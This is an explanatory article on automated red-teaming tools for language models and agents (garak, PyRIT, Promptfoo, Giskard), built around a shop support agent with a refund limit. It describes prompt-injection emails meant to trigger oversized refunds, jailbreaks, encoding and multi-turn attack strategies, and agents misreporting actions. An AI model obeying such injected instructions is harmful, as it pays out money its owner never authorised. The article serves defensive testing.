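# Automated red-teaming frameworks for AI systems: outside assessment tools and frameworks built into development pipelines

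## What automated red teaming does, and the two places it is used

Automated red teaming uses software to attack an AI system and find out where it fails. A framework sends the system many hostile inputs, judges the responses and reports how often the attacks worked. Most of the systems tested run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text. Some are models on their own, and others are agents, programs that let a model take actions such as sending email or paying out money. Security staff and researchers use these frameworks to probe a finished system from outside, and software developers use them as tests that run whenever they change an application.

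### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired specialist "tiger teams" to do much the same job. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, *red team*, still follows the military model. It defines a red team as an authorised group that imitates an adversary's attacks on an organisation to show what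 a successful attack would do and which defences work.

Red teaming also has a broader sense. The British government's announcement *New Red Teaming Handbook published* describes it as a range of critical-thinking techniques that help people make decisions and overcome their biases. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has mostly lost this side of the practice and now looks for flaws in models that already exist. That seems a fair description of automated testing, which can try ten thousand inputs on a customer-service chatbot but doesn't evaluate whether a chatbot should handle refunds at all.

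AI red teaming has also grown apart from cybersecurity red teaming, the field it came from. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about red teams in cybersecurity and 99 about red teams for AI. None of the cybersecurity papers mentioned exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to merge, since a real attacker takes whichever route is easiest. They concede, though, that AI failures differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities. A typical software vulnerability comes from an isolated mistake, such as a badly configured access control, and a small code change often fixes it. Model failures may appear only in rare situations that nobody predicted. They are hard to explain afterwards, and many have no known fix. Testers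 have to provoke these failures because reading the code won't reveal them.

### Why testers automated it

Anyone with internet access and a decent command of a language can attack an LLM, so there are far more possible attacks than a team could write by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

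An LLM can answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 article from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which CAISI staff tried to make an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

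Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) note in *garak* that companies update their models while people are using them, sometimes from one day to the next. A careful manual assessment may therefore describe a system that no longer exists. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that fully manual testing became impractical for Microsoft's AI Red Team as the number of products grew and they gained new abilities, such as handling images and operating tools. They also say that automation should not remove people from the process, because someone still has to choose which risks matter, and in fields like medicine only an expert can tell whether an answer is dangerous.

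The basic idea of automated red teaming dates from 2022, when Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one language model to attack another. The attacking model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Nobody had to write a test by hand. The attacker and the chatbot were the same model, Gopher, given different prompts. Frameworks that anyone could download followed. Derczynski and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, described garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) in 2024. Microsoft's red team released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), which grew out of one-off scripts and had been used in more than 100 operations by 2024, according to Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024). Promptfoo's first open-source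 release, in 2023, was a tool for developers to evaluate prompts and models. Its makers added attacks later, once they saw that testing ordinary use was not enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source, according to Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI*.

### The four parts of a framework

These tools look quite different on the surface, but they share a design. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, worked through the code of four of them, including garak and PyRIT, and found the same basic parts in each:

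- The **target** is the model or application under test.
- The **attack source** supplies the hostile inputs.
- The **judge** decides whether each attack succeeded.
- The **report** collects the results.

The judge is called a "detector" in garak, a "scorer" in PyRIT and an "evaluator" by Brokman and colleagues. Confusingly, the target is called a "generator" in garak, because it generates text.

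Suppose a shop has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and may refund up to $100. A tester wants to know whether an email can make it pay out more. The attack source produces a message that looks like a complaint about a late parcel but also contains an instruction to refund a larger sum. The framework delivers the message as a customer would. (PyRIT can send an attack by email or place it on a web page.) The agent might refund $20, pass the case to a person, or obey the instruction and pay $400. The judge checks for a refund above $100. The report then stores the email, the agent's response and the verdict, and the framework moves on to the next attack.

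This is an indirect prompt injection, NIST's (2025) term for instructions placed in material the system reads, such as an email or web page, that divert it from its user's task. The user here is the shop, which wants its inbox handled, and the attacker is a third party. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. Injection works because an agent's developers usually have to combine their trusted instructions with outside data in a single input, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

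A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. An example would be a message from one of the shop's employees, typed in a chat window, that persuaded the agent to exceed its $100 limit. A tester can type a jailbreak straight into the chat box but has to place an injection somewhere the agent will come across it while doing its job.

The judge's task is hard because an agent may claim to have paid a refund when it hasn't, or pay one and say nothing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which people attacked agents by hand. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The judge also needs a suitable rule. If it looks only for refunds above the shop's $100 limit, it will miss a $90 refund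 to somebody who never bought anything. After interviewing 22 people who design and evaluate collections of attacks, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that whoever chooses the prompts and categories also decides what counts as harm.

Attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack comes from a list written before the test begins. With an adaptive attack, the attack source uses the target's responses to revise the attack. For example, if the support agent ignores the first email, the next email might use another pretext. Attacks written by an LLM are not necessarily adaptive, since the LLM may never receive the target's responses.

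Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that weren't used to develop them. Because people developed the new attacks, the result is weak evidence of how well an automated program adapts, but it shows that a model can resist most existing attacks and still be very vulnerable to new ones.

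The main figure in most reports is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. If a tester sends the support agent 200 emails, ten for each of 20 goals, and six succeed, reaching three of the goals, the ASR is 3% of attacks or 15% of goals. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by attempts. Their 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ASR also depends on the judge and on the attackers' skill, so ASRs from different tests are often not comparable.

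### Outside the system and inside the pipeline

People, usually security staff or researchers, use an outside assessment tool to probe a finished system through its ordinary interface. A pipeline framework keeps its tests with the application's code and runs them automatically when the application changes. It builds on continuous integration (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing software each time its code changes.

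Outside testers and developers usually both attack with black-box access, which means they send inputs and read outputs without using the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the application's code. The shop's developers can read their own code, but their test emails reach the agent just as a customer's would. NIST notes that a setup with an attacking model, a target and a judge requires only that they can query one another. The main exceptions are attacks in which the attacker uses the target's weights to calculate the wording. Even these can sometimes work on a closed system if the attacker first develops them on a model whose weights are public.

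The two uses differ in who runs the test, when they run it, how much they tell the framework about the application, and what happens to the result. For example, the shop might hire a security consultant shortly before launch. The consultant runs garak or PyRIT against the agent, perhaps knowing only that it answers customers' emails. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak for such users, namely penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and security operations teams. The consultant reports the findings, and somebody else has to act on them. Microsoft divides the work in the same way, with its red team identifying risks and its product teams responsible for fixing them.

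The shop's developers, by contrast, know about the $100 limit and know that one customer must never see another's orders, so they can write both rules into the tests. Suppose a developer rewrites the agent's instructions to make it sound friendlier, and the new wording also makes it more likely to pay. The CI system runs the attacks before the change goes live. If too many succeed, the change fails a gate, a rule that blocks any change whose test results are worse than a set threshold. The developer who just made the change sees whether it passed and can still undo it. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they started the company so that developers could test their AI applications systematically, and Promptfoo lists automated checks in CI among the tool's uses.

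The difference between an outside assessment tool and a pipeline framework depends more on how a product is used than on the product itself. Developers can run Promptfoo by hand from the command line, and garak's makers also meant it for teams that assess each new model programmatically. Outside testers can also make use of knowledge about the application. Giskard, another of the tools that Brokman and colleagues compared, uses a description of the target to tailor some of its attacks. A team that ran garak on every code change and blocked any release with a bad score would be using it as a pipeline framework.

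## How outside assessment tools probe a finished system

The shop's consultant knows little about the support agent, but enough to use either garak or PyRIT. With garak, the consultant can run a large stock of ready-made tests on the agent and see which ones cause trouble. PyRIT suits somebody who already has a particular harm in mind and wants to build an attack around it.

### A garak scan from start to finish

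The consultant first connects garak to the agent through what garak calls a generator. Garak comes with generators for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, for models on the consultant's own computer, and for any web service whose request format the consultant describes in a short file. In the design of Derczynski and colleagues, a generator can also be any Python function that takes text and returns text. The support agent works by email, so the consultant would probably write a function that emails each prompt to the shop's inbox and waits for the reply.

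That choice limits what the scan can find. If the function returns only the agent's reply, the scan will miss a refund that the agent pays without mentioning it. The consultant could have the function add the payment record to the returned text if the shop gives access to it.

The hostile prompts come from probes, small programs that each try to bring out one kind of failure. Garak now has more than 190 of them, according to its download page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Some try well-known jailbreaks or hide an instruction in an unusual text encoding. Others look for failures that need no attacker in the conversation. One asks for programming help and checks whether the target recommends software packages that don't exist, because a criminal could register an invented name and publish malware under it. By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five responses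 to each prompt, but the consultant can also choose a single probe or a family of them.

Before a prompt goes out, a buff may put it into lower case, paraphrase it, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues liken this to fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it inputs that its programmers didn't expect. A buff can return several versions of each prompt, so the number of prompts in a scan grows quickly when buffs are used.

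Detectors then examine the responses. The simplest search for telltale words. The detector for invented packages looks up each package name in a public index, and others are classifiers trained to recognise content such as toxic text. A harness coordinates the probes and detectors. The default one takes each probe in turn, looks up its detectors, and passes them the responses.

For each pairing of probe and detector, garak prints a row with a count such as 840/840, meaning that all 840 responses were acceptable. It marks the row FAIL if even one response is bad, so the label means little without the failure rate printed beside it.

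The scan produces a full log, a log of hits and an HTML report. The full log records every attempt, including the prompt, the probe and its settings, the target's output and the detectors' verdicts. Anyone who doubts a verdict can judge the stored responses again without repeating the attack. The log of hits contains only the exchanges that a detector counted as failures. The HTML report summarises the results for people who don't read the logs and lists the most effective probes first.

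### Exploring against benchmarking

Garak is modeled on Nmap, a 1997 program that maps computer networks. Nmap sends packets of data to the machines on a network and uses the replies to identify which services they are running. Garak sends prompts instead of packets. The workflow is similar, but a language model's replies are much harder to interpret. Technical standards define how a network service should answer a packet, whereas the right answer to a request for a violent story depends on what the model's owner wants. Derczynski and colleagues accept this, arguing that a model whose owner has set no policy has no failure mode, and that drawing nasty text out of it "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

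Derczynski and colleagues also argue that security testing should explore a system rather than only benchmark it. A benchmark is a set of tests for comparing systems, and it works only if its designers already know which vulnerabilities matter and which attacks expose them. Red teams exist to find what the designers didn't think of. Benchmarks also become less useful once their prompts are public, because developers fix the problems those prompts reveal and the prompts may end up in training data. Scores then rise while the test covers less and less of what attackers are doing. Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, especially since every user can configure the scan differently.

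This seems right as an argument about how to choose tests, but garak only partly follows it. Many of its built-in probes follow a fixed plan, which its makers admit can make an audit brittle. To address this, they trained a small model (GPT-2) to generate attacks, using conversations in which people had got a chatbot to misbehave. This attack generator adapts to the target's replies. It drew toxic responses from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for the open model OPT 6.7B. However, the training conversations were public and other developers had already used them to make models safer, so there was a good chance that the targets had been trained on them. The log of hits helps here because users can retrain the generator on attacks that worked in earlier scans.

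Users also want to compare scores. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists confidence intervals for attack success rates among the additions in garak 0.14.1, and these are mainly useful for comparing rates. Version 0.14.0, from February 2026, added a second configuration file format, which makes garak easier to control from other programs. The current version, 0.18.0, mixes static and adaptive probes, and NVIDIA lists probes for agents, images and audio as well as text. The original probes were all in English, but the documentation now covers translation.

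### Building a campaign in PyRIT

PyRIT leaves more of the work to its operator. Microsoft's documentation compares the components to Lego bricks, which an operator can swap and recombine. Most of them have a counterpart in garak:

| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system under test | Generator | Target |
| Supply the hostile input | Probe | Dataset and attack |
| Alter the input before it goes out | Buff | Converter |
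| Judge the response | Detector | Scorer |
| Keep the record | Full log and log of hits | Memory |

A dataset holds material such as prompts, jailbreak templates or images. An attack is the procedure that uses the other parts. The simplest attack takes one prompt, runs it through any converters, sends it to the target and has the response scored. A multi-turn attack repeats this process, using the results to decide what to send next. Crescendo, for instance, starts with harmless questions and works towards the goal, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) follows several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones.

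Converters can be chained, so one might translate a message and the next put the translation into a Word document. Others produce a hundred rephrasings or lay text over a picture. Scorers may return true or false, a grade on a scale, or a category, and an operator can write new scorers.

PyRIT uses its memory to run attacks as well as to record them. If the target is an LLM, PyRIT needs the earlier messages to build the next one. If the attack has placed a file in online storage, PyRIT needs the file's address to direct the target there. Lopez Munoz and colleagues let operators store this data in a small local database or in a shared one on Microsoft's cloud service, where a team can analyse it together.

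Suppose the consultant's next objective is to make the agent refund more than $100. The dataset is a handful of complaint emails, and a converter turns each one into a Word document. The campaign needs two targets because the consultant must first put the document in storage and then get the agent to open it. PyRIT allows this, since a target can be anything that receives a prompt. The consultant writes a scorer that checks the payment records and returns "true" for any refund above $100. When it returns "false", an attacking model reads the agent's reply and drafts another complaint. Afterward, the consultant can show the shop which message led to the refund and what the agent did at each step.

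Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes ready-made scenarios, each a bundle of attacks, datasets and scorers that an operator can run against a target with one command. The scenarios cover jailbreaks, data leaks, scams and psychosocial harms, among other things, and one family, named Garak, tests encodings. Operators can compare runs in an interactive shell or attack by hand through a graphical interface, CoPyRIT. Even so, *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post on a Microsoft blog (vsriramdas, 2026), describes PyRIT as a toolkit that supplies building blocks but no pipeline. According to the post, PyRIT has more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies.

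Microsoft's red team wrote PyRIT for its own use. In 2021 the company had released Counterfit, a framework for attacking older kinds of machine learning, but Microsoft (2024) found that it didn't meet the needs of generative AI, where both the principles and the threats were different. The team uses automation to handle routine tasks and identify risky areas that deserve more attention. In their paper on 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with helping operators find vulnerabilities faster and cover more of the possible risks, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. This is good evidence that PyRIT is practical across many products, but weaker evidence of how much the results improved, because the team is assessing its own software. The team agrees with garak's makers on benchmarking, insisting that it is a different activity from red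 teaming.

PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, Rubinlake reports, with a new architecture that keeps registers of the available attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers. It also took some techniques from garak, renamed several core concepts, dropped support for older scripts and changed how memory stores conversations. A team that wants to compare new findings with those from before July therefore has to convert the old records first. Version 1.1.0 followed on 4 September. The current release, 1.2.1, from Lopez Munoz and colleagues, can test complete applications by controlling a web browser and can connect directly to models from more than a dozen providers.

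### Letting an agent run the campaign

A PyRIT operator has to know which attacks suit which targets and how to set them up. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) argue that operators now spend more time building attack workflows than probing targets. Dheekonda previously worked on PyRIT, and all three work at Dreadnode, a security company whose system uses an LLM agent to build these workflows.

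The operator types a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, more than 450 transforms (the equivalent of PyRIT's converters) and more than 130 scorers. It writes a Python script that combines them, runs it, collects the results and files a report. The operator can ask for a different attack or an extra transform without describing the target again. Anyone can read and rerun the script, which is useful because it may not match the operator's goal. The catalogue also includes attacks on older systems such as image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture slightly.

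How much the agent decides depends on the request. In one example from Dheekonda and colleagues, the operator names the attack, the target and the number of rounds, so the agent mostly writes the code. An unsure operator can ask for a recommendation, and the agent might suggest TAP for an unfamiliar model or Crescendo for one that has resisted single-message attacks.

In their case study, Dheekonda and colleagues tested one model, Llama Scout, which Meta released in 2025. The operator wrote no code. The agent pursued 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three types of attack and four transforms, and also ran attacks without a transform. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The team reports an attack success rate of about 85%.

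It is unclear what the 85% measures. The results include 573 "findings", which is 85% of the 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks (59.5%) are classed as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, and the target refused the other 253. Even if every jailbreak and partial success produced a finding, at least 152 findings must have come from refused attacks, and 152 is also the number of findings rated "low" in severity. The 85% could also refer to goals, since 58 of 68 goals would give the same figure. The rates for each type of attack (100%, 100% and 96%) don't settle the question, because an overall rate that measured the same thing couldn't be lower than all of them. The 59.5% is the safer figure for how often an attack worked.

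Even that figure depends on scores from Kimi K2, the same model that wrote the attacks. Llama Scout was also an easy target, with a reported success rate of 80% even when no transform was used. Almost any choice of attack would have looked good against it, so the study provides little evidence about whether the agent chooses well. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's.

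The paper's title describes a reduction "from weeks to hours", but Dheekonda and colleagues measured only the hours. They did not time a person doing the same job with PyRIT or garak, and they expect a full assessment, with every type of attack and harm, to take days. The system probably saves its operators a lot of coding, but the total saving is uncertain because somebody still has to check the findings, and the evidence so far comes from the company that makes the system.

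### What the labels in a report mean

Reports from these tools often group findings under headings from published frameworks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on LLMs. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out how organisations should identify, measure and manage risks. Dreadnode's system attaches labels from all three. In garak, each probe has tags for OWASP's risks and several other schemes, including the EU's AI Act.

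The shop's security manager can use the labels to pull up every result about prompt injection, or ask the consultant to run only the probes with that label. The labels also give them both common names for the problems they discuss.

These labels are poor evidence of coverage, though. A garak probe has its tags before the scan begins, and Dreadnode's system assigns labels automatically based on the goal category and attack type. A label therefore identifies the kind of test but not how thorough it was. A report with results under all ten OWASP headings might contain only one weak test for each. An empty heading may mean that the target resisted every attack or that nobody tested that category. A NIST label on a finding means that somebody measured a risk, but the organisation may have done nothing about it.

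The headings can also mislead. The Llama Scout attacks were jailbreaks sent directly to the model as requests, and Dreadnode's labels for the findings include OWASP's "Prompt Injection" category, which covers direct manipulation by a user. A manager who saw hundreds of findings under that heading might wrongly suppose that emails or web pages had hijacked the model. Derczynski and colleagues point out that sorting the same garak results by a different taxonomy changes where the failures appear to cluster, and they advise choosing a taxonomy that fits the application.

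Severity ratings need similar care. Dreadnode's system bases them on the category of the goal and a score for how fully the target complied. Misuse of an agent's tools becomes "critical" at a score of 0.9, so the shop's agent could get the same rating for a $101 refund as for a $10,000 one. In the case study, a job advertisement with gendered language scored the maximum of 1.0 and received a "high" rating. The dashboard shows results based on a model's unreviewed scoring until someone checks them. Reviewers can change a verdict or a severity rating, and the system then recalculates the totals.

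### Where outside tools break down

A fixed probe can find only the weakness its author had in mind, so a clean scan is reassuring mainly about known attacks. In CAISI's tests, newly developed attacks did far better than existing ones. Adding a new attack to garak takes only a short piece of Python, but someone has to discover the attack first.

A more basic problem for the consultant is that the stock probes don't cover the shop's own rules. They can test whether the agent will produce slurs or malware, but not whether it obeys a $100 limit or keeps one customer's orders from another. The agent could pass the whole scan and still pay $400 to a customer who tells a sad story. A probe may also report a failure where the owner sees none. For example, a service that helps moderators classify abuse may have to quote it. An operator can write the shop's rules into a custom scorer or detector,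 as the consultant did for refunds, but must first ask the shop what the rules are.

Some faults lie outside the conversation. Derczynski and colleagues exclude problems such as weak access controls from garak's scope and recommend using it alongside other security tools. If the shop's database lets the agent open any customer's record, the scan may never reveal that flaw.

Many online services limit how many requests a user can send per minute, which slows high-volume testing. The Llama Scout study ran about 43 trials a minute. At ten a minute, the same work would have taken nearly 13 hours instead of three. The company that hosts a model may also block the attacks. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for models from the AI company Cohere, because its interface rejected the toxic prompts that their attack generator wrote. Such a block is a real defence if attackers face it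 too, but it leaves the model behind it untested, and a careless evaluator could record the blocked prompts as attacks that the model resisted.

A successful attack on an agent can do real harm. The shop's agent pays out money, whereas a chatbot that fails a test only produces some unpleasant text. If six of the consultant's 200 emails each drew a $400 refund, the test would cost the shop $2,400. Even when attacks fail, the agent may pass doubtful cases to the staff, who would then spend their day on invented complaints. Planting an instruction on a public web page is worse still, because somebody else's agent could find and obey it after the test has ended.

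Derczynski and colleagues compare garak to Metasploit, a widely used collection of working attacks on ordinary software. Because either tool can affect live systems, they say testers should have proper authorisation. This is harder to arrange for an agent, because the shop can authorise attacks on its own agent but not on the systems of the payment company or any other business that the agent can reach.

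The obvious precaution is to attack a copy of the system that has test accounts, pretend money and no connection to the outside world. Rubinlake recommends trying PyRIT on this kind of staging system and keeping the transcripts in an isolated environment, because they contain harmful prompts and possibly leaked data. However, the agent may act differently in a copy if, for example, the order database holds only three customers and the payment tool approves everything, which would make a clean result less convincing.

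Containment matters even more when an agent runs the campaign. In Dreadnode's case study, the operator described the goals and reviewed the results, and the software did everything in between. This was acceptable with Llama Scout, which could only produce text. If the target were the shop's live agent, the attacking agent would send messages that no person had read to a system that can issue refunds. The operator would have to restrict both agents' accounts and network connections before the test began, because any refunds would already have been issued by the time the report arrived.

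## How pipeline frameworks test every change

Before each change reaches customers, a pipeline framework runs attacks that it generates from the shop's own rules, which the consultant had to ask for.

### Inside a Promptfoo run

A run begins with a configuration file that the developers keep with the application's code. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, its main parts are the target, the plugins, the strategies and the purpose. The purpose is a plain description of the application that both the attacking model and the judge use, so vague wording weakens the attacks and the verdicts. Promptfoo's example, for a healthcare assistant, covers which records the assistant may and may not open and its different kinds of user. The shop's version would describe an agent that answers customers' emails, looks up the sender's own orders and refunds up to $100.

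Developers can add their own rules as custom policies, and Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* advises every team to do so. One of Promptfoo's sample policies forbids disclosing another customer's order, and another forbids refunds outside the return window unless the customer has a manager-approved exception code. Promptfoo recommends putting one rule in each policy, naming any exceptions, and mentioning the pressure tactics people are likely to try. Each policy gets its own attacks and result, so a developer can see, for example, that the system broke the refund rule but followed the privacy rule.

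Plugins generate the test cases. Each covers one kind of risk and produces five cases by default, usually with a language model, although some plugins use published attack collections instead. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), the security firm NVISO tries Promptfoo on a practice application and combines three plugins for access control. One looks for actions that the application performs without checking the user's permission, such as issuing a refund that only staff may approve. Another looks for records that it opens without checking permission, such as another customer's order. The third tests whether it respects users' roles. Generated prompts can reveal missing checks but can't prove that none are missing, so these plugins can't guarantee the complete coverage of access control that NVISO hoped for.

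Strategies then rework the test cases. A simple strategy encodes the text, while a more elaborate one escalates over several messages in a conversation with the target. A comment in a copy of Promptfoo's example file on DagsHub gives the total number of tests as tests per plugin × number of plugins × (1 + number of strategies). With six plugins, five tests each and three strategies, the shop would have 5 × 6 × (1 + 3) = 120 tests.

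Promptfoo sends these attacks to the running application. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, it supports more than 30 types of target, including web services, automated browsers and scripts that the developers write themselves. The shop could use a script like the one the consultant needed for garak. The script would connect to a test inbox and return the payment record along with the reply. If an attack fails, Promptfoo can write a follow-up based on the earlier attempts and continue until one succeeds or it reaches a limit.

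One setting controls which model writes the attacks and which model grades the responses. The default is a model from OpenAI, which owns Promptfoo. Developers can correct the grader with written guidance, which overrides the standard criteria where they conflict, or with sample responses marked pass or fail. For instance, the shop might add a sample marked pass in which the agent refunds exactly $100, because an overly strict grader could mistake that for a breach.

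Finally, the framework reports the result to the CI system through an exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes. CI systems treat any code except zero as a failure. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the code is 100 when the pass rate falls below a threshold. The default threshold is 100%, so one successful attack is enough to stop the change. Promptfoo can also save the results as a web page, or in a standard format that CI systems display alongside their other tests.

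In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Webster, who runs the company behind Promptfoo, writes that Promptfoo discovers vulnerabilities unique to an application, while garak checks for known ones. A test written from the shop's refund policy can find faults that a stock probe can't, but Webster gives no results from running both tools on the same application. The description of garak's attacks as a static library is also out of date, since garak now has adaptive probes too.

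### How Giskard derives requirements

Giskard uses a language model to write many of the rules as well as the attacks. In version 2 of the library, several detectors used generated requirements for the application, and the defaults were four requirements and five samples, according to Giskard's *Detectors for LLM models*. Giskard (2026) announced version 3 in April, and Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* describes the new scan as the old one's successor.

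The developer starts with a short description of the application. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* gives the example of a bank's support agent that answers questions about accounts and cards, must refuse to give investment advice and must never disclose another customer's data. For each of its built-in categories of harm, Giskard uses a model to write rules in plain language. Each rule becomes one scenario, in which a model writes a realistic attack and may continue it for up to three turns. The judge then checks the conversation to see whether the agent followed the rule. For a shop's support agent, the unqualified advice category might produce a rule against giving legal opinions on a faulty kettle, and the attack would be a customer asking whether to sue.

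Every verdict refers to a written rule, so a developer can see what the judge was enforcing and disagree with it. This helps because some of the rules don't suit the application. According to Giskard's older documentation, a detector for leaked information may flag a business for giving out its own contact details. In a newer demonstration, a customer asked a shop's bot for products for women with fair skin. The bot recommended make-up, and the judge failed it under a rule against stereotypes, although most shops would call the recommendation good service.

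Giskard's description matters even more than Promptfoo's purpose. Giskard tells developers that the scan will attack the constraints they write into the description. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* explains that the models can't see the source code or tools unless these appear in the description or the conversation. If the shop leaves out the $100 limit, the scan has no basis for testing it.

Besides attacks based on the description, Giskard replays fixed collections of known attacks. It can also run garak, an outside assessment tool, against the same agent as part of the pipeline. When a developer caps the number of scenarios, Giskard divides them among the generators at random, and some may get none. The report then shows zero failures for an untested threat, so it helps to check the number of scenarios before the number of failures.

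### Tests built into larger platforms

Developers may also find these tests in software they already use. GenAIScript, a Microsoft tool for scripting language models, runs Promptfoo's red-teaming tests on a script when the developer names a set of plugins, such as the one based on OWASP's ten risks. The grader must be a model from OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. GenAIScript turns off Promptfoo's remote service for writing attacks by default, but developers can turn it back on.

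The last restriction could affect the results. Promptfoo warns that attacks written without its service may be of lower quality. The company has an interest in promoting that service, but a team can check the claim with little effort by reading a dozen of the generated attacks. If the attacks are weak, a test that finds no failures is little evidence that the system is safe.

OpenAI's developer guide *Red teaming* also directs readers to Promptfoo and recommends red teaming before deployment, alongside ordinary quality tests. Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, has its own red teaming. Its guide, also titled *Red teaming*, advises developers to keep successful attacks as a regression suite, a collection of tests for faults that might return.

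### What starts a run

Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026), an article from a company that sells evaluation software, warns that a fix may not survive later changes to prompts, models, retrieval (how the application looks up documents) or tool permissions. At the shop, a cheaper model might follow the old prompt less strictly. If a developer gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit, the agent might keep to the $100 refund limit but issue $400 in credit. A help article copied from a supplier could contain an injection.

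A CI system tests only the changes it is set up to detect. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives a sample GitHub workflow that tests a pull request, or proposed change, only if it alters the prompts folder or Promptfoo's configuration file. The code for the shop's refund tool is probably in neither place, so a developer could raise the limit without starting a test. The team would have to add the tool's code and the model settings to the list of files that trigger one.

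Other changes never pass through the code repository. The company that hosts the model may update it overnight, and the shop's staff may edit help articles in a separate system. Scheduled runs cover these cases. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* suggests replaying existing tests every day and generating new ones weekly or monthly. New tests can find weaknesses that the old ones miss. But if the failure rate rises on the day the tests change, the team can't tell whether the agent got worse or the new attacks are more effective.

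Webster writes that teams often run a small subset of tests on every pull request and a full scan each night, but gives no figures. Running fewer tests on a pull request shortens the developer's wait, since every test needs at least one response from the agent and usually another from the judge. At about 43 trials a minute, the speed of Dreadnode's Llama Scout study, the shop's 120 tests would take about three minutes if each were a single message. A nightly scan with 20 plugins, ten tests each and five strategies would have 1,200 tests and take nearly half an hour. Attacks that span several messages would take several times as long.

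### From a finding to a regression test

Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test* follows a finding from discovery to regression test, using a deliberately weak support bot for an invented shop. The first scan ran three scenarios, and the bot failed two. One failure was the doubtful verdict about make-up. The other was a real fault, in which the bot obeyed an instruction hidden in text pasted into a customer's message.

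The developer rewrote the bot's prompt, adding a rule that pasted text is data and never an instruction. On a replay of the saved suite, the pass rate rose from 33% to 67%. The verdict changed in only one of the three scenarios, the one about make-up, and the injection still worked.

The replay didn't send exactly the same injection, because when a model writes the attacks, Giskard saves the rule and the instructions for writing the attack, and the model chooses new words each time. This helps catch fixes that only recognise the old wording. But it also makes the regression test unreliable, because the attack and the verdict can both change while the agent stays the same. Promptfoo's adaptive strategies raise a similar problem because they write follow-ups during the run, so the same test case can lead to a different conversation.

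Giskard's last step is therefore a test that the developer writes by hand. It sends one fixed message, then uses a few lines of code instead of a judge to check the reply for the phrase that the injection was meant to produce. The improved bot passed, but it had just failed against another version of the attack, so the result showed only that it had resisted one wording on one occasion.

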